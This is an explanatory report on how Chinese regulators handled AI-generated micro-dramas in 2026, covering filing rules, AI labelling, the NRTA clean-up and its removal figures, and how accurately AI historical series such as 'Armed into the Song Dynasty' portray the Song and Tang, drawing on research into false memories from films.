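Budget does not matter if the main plot involves a special subject: politics, the military, diplomacy, national security, the united front (the Communist Party's work with groups outside it), ethnic affairs, religion, the courts or the police. Article 5 does not explain whether an ancient army counts as a military subject. A drama about the Song and the Jin could also count as involving ethnic affairs, because the Jurchens who founded the Jin were ancestors of today's Manchus. A maker planning such a story should ask the provincial regulator before generating anything.

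*Armed into the Song Dynasty* is hard to classify. At 100,000 yuan for compute, one season belongs in class three by budget, but ten seasons counted together would cost over 800,000 yuan. A story about soldiers at war might also be a special subject, whatever its budget. No published account seems to give the series' class.

### From filing to approval

A class-one drama needs official attention twice, before production and after it:

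1. The maker files an application form and a synopsis. It must be a broadcaster or hold a production licence, so an individual cannot file.
2. The regulator checks the synopsis and, for a special subject, may consult other government departments. The NRTA then publishes the title and the maker's name.
3. The maker produces the drama as filed. If it changes the main characters' roles or the overall direction of the story, it has to file again.
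4. The maker submits the finished drama with its subtitles, time codes and credits.
5. The regulator has 20 days to decide, including ten for an expert panel. It must give written reasons for a refusal. If it asks for changes, the maker revises the drama and submits it again.

A maker cannot take a drama to another regulator while the first is still deciding. Provinces can simplify these steps for class two.

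The process suits a finished script better than a weekly serial. A team that completed a season every eight days would always have two or three seasons waiting for a decision. The filing rule is also awkward for anyone adapting an unfinished novel, because they have to know roughly where the story is going.

Class three has no filing stage. The platform reviews the finished drama, gives it a number and reports it to the regulator through an online system. If the drama appears on several platforms, each must review its own version and issue its own number.

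All three classes must follow article 25, whose list of banned content includes distorting the history of an ethnic group and promoting "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts that deny the Party's version of history or belittle national heroes. The ban on distorting ethnic history may be another reason to call the Jin a vague "realm".

On 4 September the NRTA issued a notice on dramas that companies and individuals upload through their own accounts. Xinhua reported that platforms had to review all of these dramas and could not show special-subject dramas made by individuals. If regulators treated ancient warfare as a special subject, an individual would need a licensed company to release a battle drama.

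### What each episode must show

The opening must display the title and the licence, approval or programme number. The writer and director must have prominent credits at the start of the first episode or the end of the last.

Article 34 also requires AI dramas to show a notice in a clearly visible place in every episode. The easiest way to do this is to build the notice into the editing template.

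The article refers makers to China's general rules on labelling AI content, which have applied since 1 September 2025. The rules require a visible notice on a video's opening picture and near the player, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They forbid removing or concealing these labels. A clip reposted from the middle of an episode can lose the visible notice, so a maker may prefer to keep it on screen throughout.

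The notice tells viewers how the maker produced the pictures. It does not tell them which events or characters the writer invented.

### The clean-up and the eight measures

The two-month clean-up that began on 1 November was a response to AI drama in particular. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the NRTA said the quality of AI micro-dramas was uneven and AI was helping vulgar content return. ITHome reported that the clean-up's targets included copied faces and voices, old dramas reissued with a new title or a renamed hero, and special-subject dramas that had skipped filing and review.

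A month later, on 1 December, the NRTA called in the platforms and announced eight measures, which ITHome listed in detail:

1. **Harmful content.** Platforms must remove dramas that promote the worship of money, unhealthy relationships, violence or "feudal dregs", and clean up their charts, titles and advertisements.
2. **Formulas.** They must sharply reduce the share of five kinds of plot: domineering bosses, rebirth, comebacks by humiliated heroes, sweet romance and time travel.
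3. **Minors.** Children's dramas face stricter review, and platforms must improve their modes for young users.
4. **Addiction.** Platforms must stop paying people to watch by the end of the year and remind them more often to rest.
5. **Personal uploads.** Individuals must submit micro-dramas through a separate entrance, and platforms must review all of them.
6. **Human review.** People must review every drama. New releases have to meet the clean-up's requirements, and platforms must also put their existing libraries in order.
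7. **Qualifications.** Regulators will check that each platform has the right licence and works within it.
8. **Penalties.** During the clean-up, offenders face public criticism or a suspension of new episodes.

"Feudal dregs" is a stock phrase for backward customs of imperial China. A palace drama can hardly avoid showing concubines and kneeling servants, and the NRTA did not explain how a platform should judge whether a drama approves of such customs or only depicts them.

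The demand for human review was partly a change of direction. In its September notice, the NRTA had encouraged platforms to try reviewing user uploads while they were being shown. Two weeks later its deputy head, Liu Jianguo, said that people must check the key stages of production and the finished work, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】廣電總局：前8個月43萬部微短劇上線，AI劇佔比超九成* (2026). The December measures required human review of every title. People's Daily reported that the NRTA is drafting detailed rules to accompany the Measures. These rules may settle some of the open questions.

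### How much there is to watch

The 550,000 titles released in the first ten months of 2026 average about 1,800 a day. If each lasts two hours, watching them all once would take about 3,600 hours a day. A reviewer watching for six hours a day would finish three titles, so the country would need about 600 reviewers on duty every day, or a staff of 840 if each worked five days a week.

This estimate assumes that output stays the same, that one person watches each title once at normal speed, and that nobody needs time to discuss difficult scenes or check revised versions. Two hours is at the upper end for a micro-drama, and a length of one hour would halve the total. If each drama went to three platforms, all three would have to review it, and the total would rise to about 10,800 hours.

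Reviewing the existing libraries is more work. The 2026 releases alone would take 1.1 million hours to watch. To finish them in December, platforms would need almost 6,000 reviewers watching six hours a day, although they could save time by deleting the least popular titles without watching them.

Human review still takes little time compared with production. One of the fastest companies spends 12 person-days on a drama, and two hours of viewing would add about 2% to that. But the work falls on a few platforms, and reviewers can make mistakes. Someone watching their third two-hour drama of the day can easily fail to recognise a little-known model's face.

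### How a limit differs from a ban

The December measures restrict how platforms promote time-travel dramas, but the NRTA has not banned them. Platforms must not let recommendation systems favour formula plots or deliberately put them first in search results. They must also limit the places these plots take on charts and remove formula keywords from menus. A platform can still give a time-travel drama a number and show it legally, but viewers are less likely to come across it.

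Hongguo's app changed within days, but unevenly. On 2 December it was still promoting a drama about siblings who travel back in time, according to Gulf News' *China clamps down on vulgarity in booming microdrama sector*. By 5 December it no longer showed the "time travel" and "rebirth" tags, but a search for either word still found dramas, 盛 (2026) reported in *內地嚴打微短劇套路同質化 紅果APP不顯示「重生」「穿越」標籤*. A search for "domineering boss" found nothing, which goes further than the NRTA's published instructions on search.

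For a maker who depends on advertising income, a limit on promotion can be almost as damaging as a ban. At 24 yuan per 10,000 plays, if weaker promotion cut a drama's plays from 50 million to 12.5 million, it would earn 30,000 yuan instead of 120,000. Hongguo already had a harsher penalty for dramas that reuse the same AI faces. HK01 called it "zero traffic", which presumably means that the app keeps the drama but recommends it to nobody.

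The instruction to reduce the formulas' share is harder to interpret. The NRTA set no percentage and did not specify whether platforms should count titles, plays or recommendations. Suppose that 20 of an app's 100 dramas involve time travel. The app could roughly halve their share by removing 11, or by keeping all 20 and adding 100 dramas of other kinds. Removal is quicker, so a limit on share could still lead a platform to delete legal dramas.

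### What the removal totals count

On 1 December the NRTA gave these totals for 2026 so far:

| Content | Total | What platforms did |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or vulgar micro-dramas | 195,000 | Took them offline |
| Formulaic works | 280,000 | "Cleaned up" |
| Works with copied faces or voices | 42,000 | "Cleaned up" |

The unit in all three rows is *buci*, which combines *bu*, the counting word for a drama, with *ci*, "time" or "occasion". If three platforms removed the same drama, it would presumably count as three, and removing it again after it was uploaded again would make four. The number of different dramas is therefore probably lower than the totals, but the NRTA did not publish it.

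The unit is a whole drama, not an episode. 明報's *廣電總局推7舉措 規管網絡微短劇* (2023) reported that in an earlier clean-up, which began in late 2022, officials counted more than 25,300 dramas and 1,365,004 episodes separately. That is an average of about 54 episodes per drama.

Other official counts for 2026 used plain *bu*. The NRTA reported 68,000 illegal micro-dramas removed by 17 September and 75,000 by 6 November, an increase of 7,000 in seven weeks. If the December figure counted the same thing, platforms then removed another 120,000 in less than four weeks. The clean-up may have sped up removals, but the change of unit probably explains part of the jump.

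KBC's *China removes 500,000 microdramas in AI-Fueled content crackdown* gave a combined figure of about 500,000 productions across several separate campaigns. Adding the campaigns' figures overstates the number of dramas removed, because one drama may be counted as both vulgar and formulaic, and "cleaned up" could mean that a drama lost a recommendation or had a face replaced, as well as that it was deleted.

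經濟通 reported in September that AI works made up over 90% of the content platforms had acted against, but AI also accounted for over 90% of new releases. These figures therefore don't show that platforms removed AI dramas at an unusually high rate.

### The rumours about Hongguo

In early December, chat screenshots spread online with claims that Hongguo would remove 150,000 dramas that month and approve only 500 a day. Neither the NRTA nor Hongguo had confirmed either number by 5 December. Global Times' *China's new regulation keeps micro-drama boom going, not fizzling out* (2026) reported that some viewers found that dramas they were watching had disappeared from the app, but this does not show how many Hongguo removed.

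Reports differ on what the limit of 500 covers. Unwire.hk found that some described it as a daily review quota for 1 to 7 December, others as the total for that week, and others as a permanent daily cap on new releases. NOWnews described a screenshot in which the daily quota applied to all platforms combined.

These versions would have very different effects. Reporters counted just over 230 new dramas on Hongguo on 14 October, according to 温州新闻网's *红果短剧降智”热议背后，平台日活1.68亿，已超“爱优腾芒”四家总和* (2026). If that day was typical, a cap of 500 a day would not reduce the number, but a cap of 500 a week would cut it by nearly 70%. A national limit of 500 a day would cut releases by more than 70% from the year's average.

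HK01 repeated another unconfirmed claim, that Hongguo would now favour costume romance, martial arts and fantasy. If true, this would encourage makers to set their dramas in an unspecified dynasty rather than depict recorded events.

### Reasons and objections

The NRTA said the platforms' excessive focus on traffic and entertainment produced vulgar and repetitive dramas. It also worried about how long people watch. The broadcaster CCTV cited an industry report that put average use of micro-drama apps at 129 minutes a day. Leng Song of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told CCTV that young people have less self-control and find cliffhangers hard to resist.

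The political context made the campaign more important. On the day of the meeting, the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay by Xi Jinping on controlling the internet, and UDN reported that participants studied it at the meeting. Xi warned in the essay that the Party could not stay in power for long unless it mastered the internet.

The strongest argument for limiting formulas is economic. Zhu Wei, of the China University of Political Science and Law, told Global Times that creators follow traffic, so a popular plot attracts many copies. He expected fewer hits in the short term but a healthier industry later. Tang Yonghua argued in People's Daily that imitators reduce the income of careful makers and waste good ideas. If so, promoting copies less could help a small team with an original script.

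Platforms still have to identify copies. ITHome reported that in October Hongguo defined formulaic dramas as those with very similar premises, relationships, key scenes and plot devices that differ only in small details. Read strictly, this definition could include three licensed adaptations of one novel. Lianhe Zaobao asked how more than 20,000 titles had passed review before Hongguo acted against them.

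In Global Times' *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing* (2026), the lawyer Guo Xiaowei objected to judging a drama by the elements it contains. He said that a rich character does not prove that a drama promotes materialism, and that a removal decision should identify the scenes and the rule they broke. Makers of class-one dramas already have a right to written reasons for a refusal. Articles 17 and 33, which cover platform review, give no such right to makers of class-three dramas, which include most AI dramas.

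Many viewers liked the plots. 盛 quoted a Weibo user who complained that officials banned whatever people enjoyed, and one viewer quoted by UDN called micro-dramas the only pleasure they had left. Others were tired of seeing another rebirth plot whenever they opened the app. People in the industry feared that at least half its workers could lose their jobs, according to HK01, and some called the campaign an attack by the traditional film business on cheap AI drama.

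### Support for filmed drama

That suspicion has some basis in policy, because officials openly prefer filmed drama. HK01 reported that under a plan the NRTA published on 14 May, six major platforms are to spend at least 6 billion yuan on making and promoting good live-action micro-dramas. At 800,000 yuan each, 6 billion yuan would pay for 7,500 filmed costume dramas if it all went on production. The NRTA is also telling platforms to open special sections for live-action work.

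The Measures help filmed drama less directly. Article 31 encourages platforms to give priority to dramas with a regulator's licence or approval. Cheap AI dramas on ordinary subjects have only a platform number, so they do not qualify for priority.

联合早报's *8亿中国人看的短剧90%靠AI生成 广电总局将掏钱扶持真人剧* (2026) reports mixed reactions to the September announcement of this support. Supporters wanted to reward actors and crews and disliked AI dramas that copied faces and music. Sceptics joked that the old industry was protecting its livelihood, and one asked why so many people chose AI drama if it was so bad.

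### Why state media praised a time-travel drama

On the CCTV programme about the December measures, Leng cited *Armed into the Song Dynasty* as an example of good work. He conceded that its AI production might not be especially polished, but said it fitted Song history into a believable time-travel story and taught viewers something. Tang had already praised it during the clean-up because its heroes have no magical "system" and must adapt to the period. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the Jiangxi propaganda department praised it one day after the NRTA announced the clean-up.

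These positions are compatible if officials object to repetition rather than to time travel itself. Global Times argued that the campaign targeted cheap, formulaic work rather than any particular type of story. A successful series about Song history also suits the NRTA's wish for micro-dramas that pass on Chinese culture, and lets officials show that they don't oppose amateurs or AI.

Removing the "time travel" tag is cruder than this reasoning, because it hides careful and careless dramas alike. *Armed into the Song Dynasty* is now famous enough for viewers to search for it by name, but its early seasons drew few viewers. A similar series starting in December 2026 would get less help from the app in finding an audience.

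## Checking the history and its effect on viewers

Officials and state media have praised *Armed into the Song Dynasty* for teaching viewers about the Song. Historians can check whether the drama is accurate about the period, but only a test of viewers would show what they remember from it. There has been a good deal of fact-checking, much of it by fans, but apparently no one has tested viewers.

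### Four kinds of departure from history

| Departure | What the drama does | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Open counterfactual | Changes a known event and expects viewers to notice | Ask whether ordinary viewers know what really happened |
| Invented gap-filler | Adds something that the sources neither record nor rule out | Compare it with the known dates, places and people |
| Error of fact | Gets a date, title, object or event wrong without signalling it | Look it up in a source from the period or a standard history |
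| False picture of the period | Has people live or think in ways that were rare or unknown at the time | Ask a historian who knows many kinds of source |

One scene can contain all four. Whether a counterfactual is open also depends on what the audience knows. Most Chinese viewers know that the Northern Song fell, but few could say which events in a drama about the Southern Qi are invented.

A false picture of the period is the hardest error to spot, because every name and date in it may be right. In 2022, Lianhe Zaobao carried an interview with Zhao Dongmei, a Song historian at Peking University, about *A Dream of Splendor*, a filmed series whose businesswomen in the Song capital had, in the interviewer's words, "modern souls". Zhao said that Song women had no standing in public life. They could not hold office or normally head a household, and society expected them to succeed as wives and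 mothers. She knew of exceptions, including a scholar's daughter who never married because, according to her uncle, no man was good enough for her. A drama about that woman could be accurate in every detail and still mislead viewers who took her as typical.

### The death of Yan Jiming

In *Yanbian Qingmei*, rebels capture Yan Jiming at Changshan and use him to put pressure on his father. The *New History of Tang*, an official history finished in 1060, also records the main event. It says that after the city fell, the rebels held a blade to Jiming's neck and offered to spare him if his father surrendered. His father did not answer, and they killed Jiming.

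Press summaries of the history are less exact. Both World Journal and the Chinese outlet Ziniu News say An Lushan tried to use the son against the father. An was in Luoyang at the time, hundreds of kilometres away. His generals took Changshan and sent the father to Luoyang, where he was later killed. If the drama puts An at Changshan, that is a factual error.

In the climax, Jiming is covered in blood when he accepts his father's order to hold the city. His words were invented to fill a gap, since neither the *New History* nor his uncle's manuscript records what he said. His work as a messenger during the revolt, which 許 mentioned in a plot summary, is better supported, because his uncle writes in the manuscript that Jiming's father sent him with messages.

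The heroine is obviously fictional because she comes from the present. Her engagement to Jiming is less obviously invented. The manuscript does not mention a fiancée, but a viewer could easily think the real Jiming had one.

Takoe Kino reported a complaint about how the period is portrayed, that embraces in the street look too modern. To support it, a critic would need evidence of how engaged couples from official families behaved in the 750s. Whether something looks modern is a poor guide, because Tang women also rode horses in public and played polo, which could look modern too.

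### Checking the Song series

*Armed into the Song Dynasty* treats military success as dangerous, and the career of the eleventh-century general Di Qing supports this. 楊's popular history of the period, *《不一樣的中國史9》*, describes how Di rose from the ranks with a soldier's tattoo on his face, put down a revolt in the far south and became head of the Bureau of Military Affairs. Even civil officials who had supported him objected to the promotion. Rumours spread that strange lights appeared at his house and that his dog had grown horns. The emperor dismissed him, and he died in a provincial post at 49.

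But Di lost his position in 1056, and the drama begins 66 years later. By 1122 the court had entrusted its main armies to Tong Guan, a eunuch, and it later made him a prince. The court could evidently accept a powerful commander who came from inside the palace. The idea is convincing for five armed strangers but too broad to apply to all Song generals.

The cavalry raids in the early episodes are invented but plausible. Zou Di's (2022) study of the Song's northern armies, *南宋初期における北方地域の軍事力*, describes more than a century of general peace after the Song's 1004 treaty with the Liao. The exception was small clashes with Western Xia in what are now Shaanxi and eastern Gansu, the region where the drama's village lies. But the Song and Western Xia had made peace in 1119, so a raid in 1122 needs some explanation.

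Zou also notes that the Jin destroyed the Liao and then attacked the Song, their former ally. In 1122 the Song court was still helping the Jin against the Liao. A story about preventing the disaster of 1127 would misrepresent how the war began if it left out this alliance, even if every battle in it were accurate.

Writing in People's Daily, Tang Yonghua described Yue Fei's great victory in the drama as a high point for the audience. If the drama sets it before the dynasty's fall, the victory is an open departure from history. The real Yue Fei was about 19 in 1122 and had only just become a soldier. His victory at Yancheng came in 1140. According to teaching material from Hong Kong's Education Bureau, the Jin had 15,000 cavalry there and withdrew to Kaifeng after losing. Many Chinese viewers learned about Yue Fei at school and will recognise the change, but people watching with foreign subtitles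 may not.

The banquet at which one of the soldiers argues with Li Qingzhao about Su Shi's lyrics never happened, but much of the argument has a historical basis. Chen Shidao is traditionally credited with the criticism of Su that the two discuss, and an essay attributed to Li makes a similar complaint. It is less certain that Yue Fei wrote "Man Jiang Hong", which the soldier recites. No known copy is older than the Ming dynasty, and some scholars think someone else wrote the poem.

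Sina Entertainment reported that viewers were going through the drama frame by frame to check its household registers and travel permits, and arguing over whether the Northern Song could have built a repeating crossbow. It could have, since archaeologists have found one in a tomb from the fourth century BC. It is much harder to say whether villagers could have made enough of them, and made them powerful enough to stop cavalry.

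### Where historians disagree

Some judgements about accuracy depend on which historian one follows. Tang attributed part of the drama's appeal to regret over a dynasty rich in culture but "poor and weak", a description familiar from Chinese textbooks. In *宋代“积贫积弱”说再探*, Wu Yeguo (2025) argues that both adjectives are misleading. He writes that the Song state's income was huge and kept growing, and that a dynasty lasting 320 years cannot be called weak merely because it was often on the defensive.

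Wang Yuji and Fan Xuehui's biography of the first Song emperor, *《宋太祖傳》*, gives more weight to the defeats. By the Song's own count, its armies won only one of 81 battles with the Liao. The army grew from about 200,000 men under the first emperor to 1.25 million during the wars with Western Xia in the 1040s, when it took up five-sixths of government income. Even so, Wang and Fan credit the dynasty with keeping a stable court, sustaining long prosperity and avoiding a nationwide peasant war.

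The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a state can collect a great deal of money and spend most of it on an army that loses. "Weak" describes the Song's record in war fairly well, but not its government or economy. A drama would mislead viewers if it made the whole society look weak or blamed every defeat on a few cowardly ministers.

### The case that viewers learn

Supporters argue that these dramas make people curious about history they would otherwise ignore. On CCTV, Leng Song quoted online comments calling *Armed into the Song Dynasty* a battle of evidence over Song history, and noted that the soldiers gradually adapt to Song life instead of simply winning. In People's Daily, Tang argued that audiences may want excitement but do not reject depth, and that historical stories also appeal to their feelings about family and country. Banyuetan, a magazine that Xinhua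 publishes for the Party's propaganda department, wrote on 5 November that audiences now hope for dramas that stay with them.

World Journal reported that viewers of the series were studying Song official titles and military organisation and comparing its characters with the historical sources. Someone built a website to explain the history. A popular blogger who writes as Liushen Leilei said the drama had made him realise he did not understand the Song military system.

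Ziniu News reported that *Yanbian Qingmei* led viewers to look up high-resolution copies of Yan Zhenqing's manuscript and read about the defence of Changshan, and that calligraphers posted their own handwritten copies. Others visited the Forest of Stone Steles, a museum in Xi'an that holds some of Yan's inscriptions. One viewer who had known only that the manuscript was ranked second among works in running script now saw an uncle's tears in every stroke. In September, the overseas edition of People's Daily ran an article under a headline about new ways of telling stories that bring classic calligraphy to more people.

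Zhao would probably accept part of this argument. She insisted that nobody should treat a drama as history, but said that one that leads viewers to real people and events has already done a great service. A curious viewer can correct a drama's mistake about an official's rank or a manuscript's wording in a few minutes, but correcting a mistaken idea of how people thought takes much longer.

### What the audience figures measure

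The report by 許 of more than 200 million Douyin searches for topics related to *Yanbian Qingmei*, which Takoe Kino repeated, is probably wrong. In late August, the Shanghai outlet 上观新闻 described the 200 million as plays of videos on related topics, which is much more likely. The drama had a little over 100 million plays on Hongguo, so 200 million searches would mean about two for every play of an episode.

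Plays of related videos, which include clips, fan edits and reactions, measure interest in the drama. A person could add ten plays by watching ten emotional scenes without learning anything about the An Lushan rebellion.

The comments come from a small and unusual part of the audience. 上观新闻 counted more than 16,000 people who had rated the drama or joined the discussion on the platform. If 100 million plays were spread evenly over the first 48 episodes, each episode would have about two million plays, and those 16,000 people would be less than 1% of its audience. People who write long comments about Tang history may also have liked the subject before they watched.

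People were already interested in the manuscript before the drama. Taiwan's National Palace Museum, which owns it, lent it to a Tokyo exhibition in 2019 that drew nearly 200,000 visitors in six weeks, UDN reported. Advertising also played some part in visits to places connected with the story, since the drama's maker produced videos with the Xi'an museum and Shijiazhuang's tourism office.

The anecdotes are good evidence that some viewers looked things up, but they do not show how many did, whether those viewers found reliable answers, or what they remembered a month later. To measure learning, a researcher would have to test people before and after they watched, and compare them with similar people who had not seen the drama. Testing them on the invented parts would be just as important, because someone could learn as many false facts as true ones and still feel very well informed.

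### The case against

Reports of the criticism are less detailed and name fewer people. World Journal mentioned a dispute over turning history into entertainment but named no historian who had made the complaint. Official praise may have discouraged some academics from criticising the series in public, or the dispute may just be among viewers.

The most serious objection is that the drama can comfort viewers about a national defeat while teaching them a false cause for it. The novelist began with his regret over 1127, and the drama lets viewers watch that defeat being undone. If five determined soldiers can rescue the Song, the dynasty seems to have fallen because it lacked courage or better weapons. Wang and Fan point instead to lasting problems with the army, and Zou points to the collapse of a balance among several states. The drama's suspicious court and limited ammunition make it less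 misleading, because they give the heroes problems that bravery cannot solve.

Tang thought it normal for a micro-drama to simplify conflicts, but critics could consider that a reason for concern.

Realistic pictures can also make invented details seem historical. After Li Qingzhao appeared in the series, viewers quoted by World Journal said she seemed to have walked out of an old painting and had a sense of history that filmed television could not match. The team had based her on a Song painting, but it showed other women. One admirer of *Yanbian Qingmei* said that the histories recorded only that Yan Jiming was killed, and that the drama had "given back" a dashing young man. However, the young man's personality came mostly from the writer.

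Imagined versions of history are older than AI. Zhao pointed out that people of the Yuan, Ming and Qing dynasties largely imagined the Song dynasty of traditional popular culture, with Yue Fei, Judge Bao and the generals of the Yang family. Video models make such versions cheaper to produce and much more like photographs.

### What people remember from historical films

The best-known experiments are in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (Butler and colleagues, 2009). Participants read accurate texts on historical subjects and watched clips from popular films about some of those subjects. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on others. Before watching, participants received no warning, a general warning that films can contain errors, or a specific warning that named the error and gave the correct fact. A week later, they answered questions about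 what the texts had said.

When the film and text agreed, watching the clip raised correct recall by about half compared with reading alone. When they disagreed, participants gave the film's version up to half the time, even though they had read the correct one. The specific warning greatly reduced these errors, but the general warning made little difference.

Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) then studied what happens when people look for the errors themselves. This had both "positive and negative effects", in the words of their title, so asking viewers to look for errors is less reliable than telling them what is wrong.

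Research on written fiction gives a similar result. In *Learning Errors from Fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) found that warning readers about errors in short stories did not stop them from repeating those errors later. Readers who had to press a key each time they noticed a mistake repeated fewer errors, but they still picked up some false facts.

Altered images can also change memories of real events. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, showed 299 people either original or doctored photographs of two protests, in Beijing in 1989 and Rome in 2003. Those who saw the Beijing photograph with crowds added remembered more people taking part.

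There seems to be no published experiment on AI historical drama. The closest experiment with AI video is *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), by Pataranutaporn and colleagues. Two hundred people looked at a set of pictures, did an unrelated task, and then saw the same pictures again, either unchanged or altered in one of three ways. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited pictures reported about twice as many false memories as those who saw the unchanged pictures, and were more confident in them. However, the participants were remembering pictures they had just seen rather than learning about history.

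### How far this applies to micro-dramas

The classroom experiments resemble micro-dramas in that both use short, vivid scenes that mix true and false details, with no easy way for viewers to tell them apart. But Butler's participants also had an accurate text to read. Most people who watch a micro-drama on a phone have no such text to contradict the false details, so they may be more likely to believe them.

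The effect is probably stronger for a long series than in the experiments, where participants saw only short clips. Someone who watches 1,000 episodes may hear the same wrong title or the same explanation of a defeat dozens of times, and repetition generally makes a statement seem more true.

The time-travel plot may remind viewers that other things in the drama are invented, because they know that modern soldiers did not fight in 1122. But viewers may instead decide that only the soldiers are fictional and everything around them is real, and the drama's reputation for careful research could encourage this. An experiment could test the plot's effect by showing the same false detail in a time-travel story and in a straight historical one.

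### Labels, notices and corrections

The AI label required by law does little to help viewers judge historical accuracy, because it only concerns how the pictures were made. Both generated and filmed scenes can follow the sources closely or depart from them. Even a warning about the truth of an AI video may have a limited effect. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of a person confessing to wrongdoing. Some participants who were warned and believed the warning still relied on the confession.

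A notice that the plot is fictional is more relevant, but general warnings like it helped little in the experiments. Viewers still have to work out whether the fiction includes the rifles, the battle, the official titles or all three. The notice is still worth including because it is honest and costs nothing.

Specific corrections have the best evidence behind them. A maker could put a short card at the start of an episode, as in these examples:

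| What the episode shows | A possible card |
|---|---|
| Yue Fei wins a great victory over the Jin | "Yue Fei was about 19 in 1122. His victory at Yancheng came in 1140." |
| Li Youwei is engaged to Yan Jiming | "Yan Jiming was a real person. His fiancée is invented." |
| Li Qingtang argues about Su Shi | "This meeting is invented. An essay attributed to Li Qingzhao expresses similar views." |

Ten cards of ten seconds each would add less than two minutes to a season. The most useful ones would cover details that are believable but wrong, rather than obvious errors like the rifles. The team could write the cards while it checked its designs.

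*Armed into the Song Dynasty* added a bonus video of four minutes and 35 seconds after its eleventh season, in which Wu Zhengqiang, a Song specialist at Zhejiang University, explains the recorded history separately from the fictional plot. 影视速览台, an entertainment account on Sina, called it the only part of the series with a real person on camera. The headline mentioned a dispute over an AI double, so some viewers apparently doubted that even the historian was real. According to a post by 包头日报, by 29 November the series was also on Yangshipin, the state broadcaster's video service, with a Zhejiang University history professor discussing the Liao, Song, Jin and Western Xia.

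A historian can explain more than a card can, such as why a court distrusted its generals or what an alliance was for. Zhao recorded a similar course of talks to accompany *A Dream of Splendor*. She thought historians had a duty to help once a drama had drawn people's attention, and that explaining how an unequal society worked mattered as much as supplying facts. The experiments tested single facts, so they offer little guidance on whether such talks can correct a false picture of a whole period.

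The extra's main weakness is its timing. In Butler's experiments, the warning came just before the clip and named the error in it. Wu's talk came after about 1,100 episodes, so it could not reach viewers who had already stopped watching, and those who remained had seen some of the errors up to three months earlier. The makers could use the same historian more effectively by splitting his explanations into short pieces and placing each beside the episode it concerns.
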